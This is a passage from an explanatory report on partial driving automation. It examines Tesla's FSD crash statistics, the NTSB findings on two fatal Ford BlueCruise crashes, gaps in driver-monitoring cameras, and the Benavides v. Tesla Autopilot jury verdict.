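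A 49 per cent difference is still large, and FSD has the lower rate on all four types of road. The software may be responsible for much of the difference, but Tesla acknowledges that its figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that they are "not causal estimates" of the kind a randomised experiment would give.

Drivers choose when to use FSD, and those who take over in fog or before an awkward junction move some of the riskiest driving into the manual figures. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that people who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live near better roads. The FSD figures are also limited to cars with Tesla's fourth-generation hardware, while the manual figures apparently include older cars.

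Tesla's study of lane changes suggests how strong these effects can be. It used only fourth-generation cars whose owners had enabled FSD, so the cars and owners were much better matched. Minor collisions during motorway lane changes were 99 per cent rarer on FSD, but minor motorway collisions overall were only about 52 per cent rarer. This may be partly because people change lanes by hand in the tightest situations, sometimes to avoid a crash.

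Critics also object to how Tesla counts crashes that happen after a driver takes over. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA requires carmakers to report any serious crash that happens within 30 seconds of such a system being in use. Koopman argues that a surprised driver can need more than five seconds to respond. The longer window would also include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software.

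This choice probably cannot explain the whole gap. FSD had 382 major collisions in the period. Tesla would have had to misclassify roughly 350 more FSD collisions as manual for the gap to disappear after adjusting for road type. That seems too many for a 25-second window.

Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, damage stopped the car from sending any data. Tesla also acknowledges that some fatal crashes deploy no airbag or are hard to detect because of what the car hit. A car can kill a pedestrian without setting off its airbags, so Tesla's measure is weakest for crashes that harm people outside the car. The omissions also affect manual driving data, so they distort comparisons with the US average more than comparisons within Tesla's fleet.

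Koopman concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's report contained nothing useful about whether FSD was safe. Tesla later gave European regulators a breakdown by road type, which is better evidence than that report but doesn't resolve his objection about easy miles.

It also gives a limited test of over-reliance, since collision rates might rise if drivers were becoming dangerously complacent as FSD improved. The rate fell by 43 per cent on busier urban streets between 2024 and 2025. It rose by 17 per cent on motorways, where there is less to keep a driver alert, but that increase could be due to chance.

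Tesla has less evidence from Europe. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles there without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. At North American rates, people driving Teslas manually would have had only one or two collisions, major or minor, over that distance. Thai (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions on FSD than in manual driving across five EU countries. The claim covered 65 million kilometres, over which FSD would have only about eight major collisions at its North American rate.

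Tesla told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. That figure assumed Teslas on FSD replaced every vehicle in the United States, which would include freight lorries and motorcycles.

### The 40 per cent claim

When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017, it wrote that Teslas' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Electrek reported that the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes with airbag deployment per million miles. NHTSA had calculated these figures from mileage and airbag data that Tesla supplied. Musk publicised the finding on Twitter.

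Unlike Tesla's current statistics, the comparison covered all of a car's driving before and after the car received Autosteer, whether or not the feature was in use, so drivers could not distort the result by using Autosteer mainly on easy roads. But The Drive pointed out that NHTSA did not seem to have separated the effect of Autosteer from that of automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which were already known to prevent crashes.

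Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems, a small statistics company in Maryland, asked for the data under freedom of information law. NHTSA refused, and he sued. He obtained the data and published his analysis in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), two years after the original claim.

The mileage records had many gaps. NHTSA had used mileage from only 14,791 of the 43,781 cars, according to Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. Missing miles inflate a crash rate. If a group of cars has ten crashes in ten million miles but half the miles are missing, its rate appears to be two per million miles instead of one. In NHTSA's data, the gaps inflated the rate before Autosteer, which made the later rate look like an improvement.

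Only 5,714 cars had complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed. Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report* includes Tesla's reply that the new analysis ignored most of the cars and covered about 0.5 per cent of the miles its fleet had driven by 2019. These limits are a good reason not to conclude that Autosteer caused crashes, but they don't make the 40 per cent figure reliable, which Tesla had cited for two years while outsiders could not check it.

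### Separating automated steering from emergency braking

Cars with partial driving automation nearly always also have automatic emergency braking. The NTSB accepts that emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes, but it considers the benefit of adding automated steering "more questionable".

Tesla's dossier includes a third group, mostly early Model S and Model X cars without active safety features, which had 0.643 major collisions per million miles on motorways. The rate was 0.213 for manually driven Teslas with those features and 0.118 for Teslas using FSD. About four-fifths of the total fall therefore occurs without FSD, and on other roads the share is about two-thirds to three-quarters. Some of this reflects the age of the cars rather than the safety features.

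In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the crash rates of cars with partial automation (Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017) with those of the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlights and visibility, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. It concluded that such systems were a convenience.

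In its 2026 report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB cited this study and agreed that Level 2 systems "do not necessarily enhance safety". The study is stronger evidence about those Nissans and BMWs than about the software on sale now, which can do far more. If owners seldom used their systems, the study might also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence. Koopman cites insurers' loss records, which the IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compiles by make and model, and describes Tesla's record on injury and medical claims as "lackluster". This weakens the claim that Teslas are exceptionally safe, but it is little evidence about FSD, because the records combine all of a car's driving and people still drive most Tesla miles by hand. Even if FSD halved the risk, the effect on a model's total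 claims would be small.

### Why the US record is incomplete

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use. A crash qualifies if someone dies or goes to hospital, if it involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, if an airbag deploys or if a vehicle needs towing. By the end of 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Nine other carmakers had each filed fewer than ten.

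Tesla's higher number of reported crashes does not necessarily mean that its systems are much more dangerous. Among 2023 models from companies that account for 80 per cent of US passenger vehicles, excluding Tesla, 54 per cent had automated lane centring, so Level 2 systems were already common. The NTSB thinks the gap in reported crashes largely reflects how companies find out about them. Tesla's cars alert the company automatically, and these alerts led to 83 per cent of its reports. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect such crashes and did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

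Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the other fatal crash, in Philadelphia, about a month after it happened, when the NTSB contacted the company. A company that doesn't collect information about crashes saves money, appears to have fewer of them, and has less to report and explain than one that does.

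The cars themselves may not keep the evidence, because no US rule requires a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on or what warnings it gave. The NTSB asked for such requirements in 2017. In late 2024 the Department of Transportation and NHTSA planned an early consultation on adding this information to crash recorders, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new models to record the status of their safety and accident-avoidance systems since July 2022.

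Tesla reports more crashes than any other company, but the public can learn little about them. The senators wrote that only Tesla regularly redacts the details as confidential business information. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones, none of which had been publicly linked to Autopilot or FSD. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes from the redacted federal records.

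These counts cannot show whether the risk is rising, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive. Tesla's subscriptions grew by two-thirds in the year to September 2026, so crashes could increase even if the risk per mile fell. NHTSA describes its database as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The senators asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim.

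### Driverless cars as a comparison

Crash rates are easier to interpret when a car needs no supervisor. Waymo's robotaxis drive the whole trip, so a human driver can't leave them only the easier miles. The company compares its cars' rates of specific outcomes, such as airbag deployments, with those of human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts for road type. It also publishes results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

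Waymo claims that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. The article also quotes the transport researcher David Zipper, who argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. The injury figures are considerably stronger evidence than anything available for supervised systems, but they are weaker evidence about deaths, because deaths occur on US roads only about once every 80 million miles.

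Waymo's results do not apply to Level 2 cars, which have different sensors and software and rely on a person to catch their mistakes. Tesla's robotaxis are more similar to FSD, but critics have made flawed comparisons with those too. Fortune (2026) compared 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h almost instantly, while robotaxi reports can include lighter impacts.

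### An experiment that could settle the question

Tesla's data makes it plausible that a driver using FSD crashes less often than the same driver without it. The data does not show how much of the difference the software causes, and there is no comparable evidence for most other Level 2 systems. Even if FSD were proven to reduce crashes overall, the same software with stricter driver monitoring might prevent more.

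Tesla could test whether supervised driving is safer by using the free trials of FSD it already offers. It could choose at random which owners without FSD receive a month's trial now and which receive it later, then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on. Random selection would make the drivers, cars and roads in the two groups similar, and counting all driving would keep drivers' choice to use FSD on easier roads from skewing the comparison.

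If each group had a million cars and each car drove 1,000 miles in the month, the group without FSD would have about 500 major collisions at the manual rate in the table. If the other group used FSD for 30 per cent of its miles and the software halved the risk on those miles, that group would have about 425. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States. It could run a second trial the same way to compare lenient and strict driver monitoring.

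## 2021 to 2026: systems that check whether the driver is watching

A car can enforce supervision only if it can detect whether the driver is supervising. No sensor measures attention directly, so monitoring systems track the driver's hands, eyes or both.

### Hands and eyes

A torque sensor, like the one in the Tesla at Williston, detects hands by the turning force they apply to the wheel. In the hands-required mode of Ford's 2022 Mach-E, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without that force. Hands that rest lightly on the wheel may not register, so an attentive driver gets a warning, and a weight hung on the wheel can register as a hand. The sensor also does not measure where the driver is looking.

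A camera comes closer to measuring attention. Ford mounts one on the steering column, facing the driver. Software estimates the direction of the driver's head and eyes and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds straight, the car gives a warning. It then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

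People can look at the road while thinking about something else, and no gaze camera can reliably detect that. Sunglasses, a hat or an obstructed lens may also prevent the camera from seeing the driver's eyes. The Mach-E's camera was not designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication, according to the NTSB. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on detecting irregular steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

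### How drivers behave with Level 2 switched on

The NTSB cites several on-road studies in which drivers used phones and in-car screens more, and looked away from the road for longer at a time, with a Level 2 system on than when driving manually. In one study, a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption led to considerably more of this behaviour than an older system from the same carmaker. As with crash rates, some of the difference may arise because drivers switch the system on where driving is easy, but the San Antonio crash happened on a straight, lit and quiet road.

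Warnings can become routine. In another study the NTSB cites, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel triggered a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, by NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, describes 2024 research by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps when they could do other things. Drivers therefore learn how much inattention a monitoring system allows, as the driver who died at Williston had learned with Autopilot.

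### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA opened its second Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded about half, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more.

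The agency concluded that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It found that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with software that people could use almost anywhere. The NTSB had been saying much the same since 2017. The review shows how these crashes happened, but not how often they happened per mile or whether Autopilot prevented others.

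Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis. But in December 2023, while the investigation was still open, it recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly ignored warnings. Drivers could still switch on Autosteer on roads it was not designed for.

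When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had been in crashes, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. More than a year later, NHTSA had published no conclusion. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, was still asking whether the agency had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera.

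### Tesla's later changes

Tesla began using its cabin camera to check drivers' attention in 2021. In 2024 it stopped requiring people using FSD to touch the wheel regularly, as long as the camera detected that they were watching the road. This could make monitoring more accurate and less annoying. It also made the camera the main safeguard, so a driver who could fool it faced few other checks.

Tesla officially requires drivers using Autopilot or FSD to be "fully attentive" and keep their hands on the wheel. But when someone asked Elon Musk on X in December 2025 whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting at the wheel, which nearly every US state bans, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." A driver cannot read a message and be fully attentive to the road. If FSD allows phone use in light traffic, it allows it in the conditions where drivers least expect a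 stopped car.

In his September letter, Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) says Tesla and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Some of the videos may be staged, and 43 videos from a fleet of millions cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is. But closed eyes should be among the easiest signs for a camera to detect, so even a few genuine cases would mean the monitoring can fail badly.

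NHTSA also has two investigations into FSD. It opened one in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports of the cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. An article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), cites 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

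NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2024, examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. It escalated the case in March 2026 because it was concerned that FSD might not detect that its view was impaired or warn the driver. The case now covers 3.2 million cars. Claims Journal reported no outcome for either case in September 2026.

Better driver monitoring would only partly solve these problems. An attentive driver may have no time to react if the car suddenly pulls out on a red light. In fog or glare, a driver may notice that visibility is poor without knowing how much the software can detect.

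### Comma.ai

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells devices that people can fit to their existing cars. The devices run openpilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes. The agency had learned of five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Three people died in two of them, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on in several of the crashes, but has not confirmed this for all five. The case covers an estimated 30,000 devices and began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

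NHTSA quoted advertising in which comma promised "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that could drive for hours without intervention. The company told drivers in its fine print to stay alert and ready to take over at all times.

Responsibility is harder to establish here than with Ford or Tesla, because the carmaker did not supply the software and the owner can replace it. After a Toyota with a comma device hit a stopped emergency responder's vehicle in Louisiana in February 2026, comma reported that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. If so, comma may not have written the code that was driving the car, although it sold the hardware that ran it.

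### San Antonio: five seconds without an alert

The Ford driver in the San Antonio crash of February 2024 had owned his Mach-E since it was new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He told police he was following directions to a charging station. Those directions would have appeared on the car's central screen. The table shows where he looked during the last five seconds before the crash, based on camera data that the NTSB recovered with Ford's help.

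| Where he looked | For how long | Ford's timer at the end of the look | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 1.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 second | 4.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 | 4.0 seconds |

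Ford's timer had to reach five seconds to trigger an alert, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset it. The timer never got past 1.6 seconds, so the driver received no alert, and the software classed him as attentive. In principle, someone could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96 per cent of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 530 feet each time.

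A driver can easily miss a stopped car with brief glances like his. In a laboratory study the NTSB cites, people watched short clips of driving, 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. In a simulator study of manual driving, people who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

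The car had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. The NTSB added these periods to the last four seconds and estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds. This slightly overstates what the records prove, because most of the first period must have come before the final 30 seconds. The records show that he looked away for at least 10 of those 30 seconds.

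That is exactly the limit in the current test rules of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety. To meet them, a car must:

- warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time
- detect repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30
- restart that count only after the driver has looked ahead for two seconds.

Under the three-second rule, both earlier warnings would have come at least two seconds sooner. The 10-second rule might also have produced another warning, but this is less certain. None of the driver's last three looks at the road was long enough to restart the count, but he may have looked ahead for two seconds during the three seconds between the second warning and the start of the detailed record. Even under these rules, a driver who repeatedly looked away for just under three seconds and then ahead for two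 would get no warning, despite looking away nearly 60 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear whether another warning would have saved the Honda's driver. The Honda was in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds, so it was already visible when the second warning sounded. He presumably looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but he soon looked back at the screen. The warning may have made him look at the road without understanding what was on it. A car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, so an attentive driver could probably have done the same.

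The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB listed the position of his car as a contributing factor, along with the Ford's inability to detect it and respond.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia. One had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

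The car's monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But the camera saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact, which showed her holding a dark rectangular object that looked like a phone. Investigators concluded that she was probably holding it at the top of the steering wheel, between her eyes and the road.

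The NTSB tested this in another Mach-E. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position and asked him to look at a phone held on top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. Both times, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, it correctly recorded him as looking off the road. The camera on the steering column could see the driver's face, but not what was between his face and the road. Euro NCAP's rules now require cars to detect a phone held in this position.

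The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly double the legal limit of 0.08, and said cannabis might have impaired her further. It attributed the crash to this impairment and to distraction, probably by the phone. It traced the distraction to her relying too heavily on the system and misusing it.

The evidence of over-reliance is weaker than in San Antonio. Investigators could not interview the driver, examine her phone or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. Their evidence was the way she seemed to be holding the phone and a warning she got for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. Alcohol alone might have stopped her reacting in time.

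Her speed also gave her less time to see the stopped cars, about five seconds instead of the nearly eight she would have had at 45 mph. Ford offered a cruise control that followed speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without switching it on, and could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed this loose connection between the two systems as a contributing factor.

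The NTSB did not mention Ford's driver monitoring in either statement of probable cause, although it found that the monitoring did not effectively reduce distraction in San Antonio and would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert. It had, however, named Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor in the 2018 Mountain View crash. People who read only the official causes will learn that both Ford drivers over-relied on the automation, but not that the monitoring meant to prevent this had rated both drivers attentive.

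### Ford's response

Ford publicly argued that BlueCruise had not malfunctioned. The company had already told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, which combines radar and a camera, to respond to a stationary car in such conditions. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the technology could handle. That strengthens the case for strict monitoring, because it means only the drivers could have prevented the crashes.

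The company had also done more than some of its competitors. It monitored drivers' gaze as well as torque, which the NTSB called an improvement on monitoring torque alone. The Mach-Es were 2022 models and predated the October 2025 Euro NCAP rules that the NTSB used for comparison. Even without those rules, though, a designer could have realised that a fifth of a second might be too short a look to justify resetting the timer.

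The NTSB asked Ford for driver monitoring that detects when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alerts drivers sooner. It also asked that emergency braking stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers could switch the braking off, though neither of these two drivers had. The requests cover only new vehicles. Separately, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved it to a second, more detailed stage in January 2025.

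### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024 the IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial driving automation. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD. Some tests check whether the car detects a driver holding an object like a phone, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. Others cover more than monitoring, such as whether the system works with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB wrote that the IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, but in this round BlueCruise received the lowest grade.

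Carmakers lose little by ignoring these ratings, because the IIHS does not count them towards its main safety awards, which depend on crash tests, headlights and crash prevention (IIHS, *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026). The Tesla Model Y was one of the two winners announced in September 2026. Euro NCAP, by contrast, gives its top rating only to cars with eye-tracking monitors, so European buyers who compare star ratings are also indirectly comparing driver monitoring.

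### The costs of stricter monitoring

Stricter monitoring would produce more unnecessary warnings. Careful drivers look away from the road ahead to check their mirrors and blind spots, and a system that counted every glance would sometimes warn them for doing so. Cameras can also misread a driver's face. If unnecessary warnings are frequent, drivers may start to ignore them all, and a few may look for ways to cheat the system.

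These drawbacks are a reason to measure attention better, but they do not justify every lenient setting. For example, requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets would make little difference to a driver who glances at the speedometer and then watches the road again. It would mostly affect drivers who keep looking back at a screen. Carmakers could publish how often their warnings sound and how often the driver was watching the road when they did, which would show whether a stricter setting annoys attentive drivers.

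Cameras raise more serious privacy concerns than torque sensors do. A cabin camera can record passengers and behaviour unrelated to driving, as well as conversations if it has a microphone. Owners have reason to worry about who might see the images, since Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars with one another.

However, a car can judge where the driver is looking without sending video to its maker. The module in Ford's cars saved only a few seconds of gaze data and one picture, and only when an event such as a crash or hard braking triggered it. Saving no pictures would protect privacy further but could remove evidence. Without the picture from the Philadelphia crash, investigators would have had little reason to doubt the system's record that the driver was watching the road. Storing images briefly in the car and limiting who can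 retrieve them would protect most of the driver's privacy while preserving evidence after a crash.

Limiting automation is another way, besides monitoring, to keep drivers involved. Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids automated lane centring: "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted." The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely. Drivers notice the imperfection and stay more engaged. This works only if they keep their hands on the wheel, and carmakers have to sell a system that steers slightly worse than it could.

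## 2019 to 2026: court and regulatory rulings on Tesla's design and marketing

George McGee's Tesla Model S locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention in the three months he owned it. He often got round this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On 25 April 2019 he crashed into a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and their case, Benavides v. Tesla, led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

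### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes Card Sound Road as a mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walk and vehicles stop at the roadside. As at Williston and Delray Beach, Tesla's software let the driver use Autosteer on a kind of road that the manual excluded. The software limited McGee's cruise control to 45 mph.

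McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but the car kept steering. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and gave only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides and Angulo, who were standing beside it.

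McGee admitted that he had been looking down. He said he would otherwise have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can know that he is responsible and still over-rely on the software, because he expects it to make up for his inattention.

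### The design-defect claim

The plaintiffs relied on strict liability, so they had to prove that the car was defective but not that Tesla had been careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Both tests can cover foreseeable misuse.

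The plaintiffs criticised three parts of the design. The table draws on the court's order and on Tesla's motion after the trial, Tesla (2025).

| Part of the design | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Where Autopilot worked | Tesla let drivers use it on roads its manual excluded, although Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on approved roads | Under SAE guidance, a Level 2 driver decides when and where to use the system |
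| Driver monitoring | Tesla's system recorded McGee's repeated inattention but let him restart within moments | The law does not require a foolproof product, and McGee could have reached for his phone in any car |
| Braking and warnings | The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not respond | No car on sale in 2019 could have prevented this crash |

Tesla's reply on braking is strong because the plaintiffs' experts could not name a car that would have stopped, particularly with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Its reply on monitoring is weaker because Tesla's own records showed that McGee kept looking away while driving. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the software from Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash by suspending his use of Autopilot before that day.

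Causation was harder to prove. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people use phones in cars without Autopilot, that other drivers run the same stop sign, and that McGee might have crashed anyway. Judge Beth Bloom still let the claim go to trial. She wrote that a crash can have several legal causes and that the jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. The plaintiffs had to show that this was more likely than not, so they could win despite the doubts their experts admitted.

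### The failure-to-warn claim

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows that drivers must watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and she held that reasonable people could disagree about that. She cited the name Autopilot and Musk's claims about the system, including his 2016 remark that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

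Bloom found that Autosteer's on-screen reminders to drivers were closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual repeatedly mentioned that risk, but McGee had not read the manual, which would normally defeat a claim like this in Florida. Bloom left the claim to the jury because Cummings had testified that the electronic manual was hard to use, so Tesla might have been partly to blame for McGee not reading it.

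This reasoning seems more generous to drivers than the evidence about McGee justifies. He knew the manual existed, and there was little sign that he had tried to read it. But experiments since Skitka's suggest that a better-placed warning might not have changed his behaviour much, so the design claim is more important than the warning claim.

Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders therefore cannot sue for negligent misrepresentation over exaggerated advertising, even if the advertising made the driver who hit them less careful. They have to show instead that the product or its warnings were defective.

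### How the jury divided the loss

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports, and Angulo's losses at $70 million.

| | Whole award ($ million) | McGee's 67% ($ million) | Tesla's 33% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the Benavides family | 59.00 | 39.53 | 19.47 |
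| Compensation for Angulo | 70.00 | 46.90 | 23.10 |
| Punitive damages | 200.00 | Does not apply | 200.00 |
| Total | 329.00 | 86.43 | 242.57 |

Tesla owes far more than a third of the $129 million loss because the jury also imposed punitive damages for Tesla's own conduct. The jury set these for Tesla alone and did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault.

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he did not owe them the $86 million. Few private drivers could pay close to that much, so when a jury assigns most of the fault to a driver, the victims may never receive most of their compensation, even though the maker could afford it.

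Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025), and the verdict cost it four times as much.

### Why Bloom upheld the verdict

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It blamed McGee alone and objected to evidence about other crashes, Musk's predictions and its handling of the crash data. It said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the jury a false story about a cover-up, although Bloom had already rejected their accusation that Tesla acted in bad faith. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

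In February 2026 Bloom refused Tesla's requests. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. She also rejected Tesla's calculation of Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is usually three times the compensation. She based the limit on the full $129 million in compensation, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages.

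### The case for reversal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026 several groups filed briefs supporting it.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three allied groups argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for innovating. The plaintiffs said the Model S needed camera monitoring and limits on where it could steer itself because it had Autopilot. They did not claim that every car needed these features, so Tesla might have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax". It also warns that juries judge old designs by newer standards, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end crashes.

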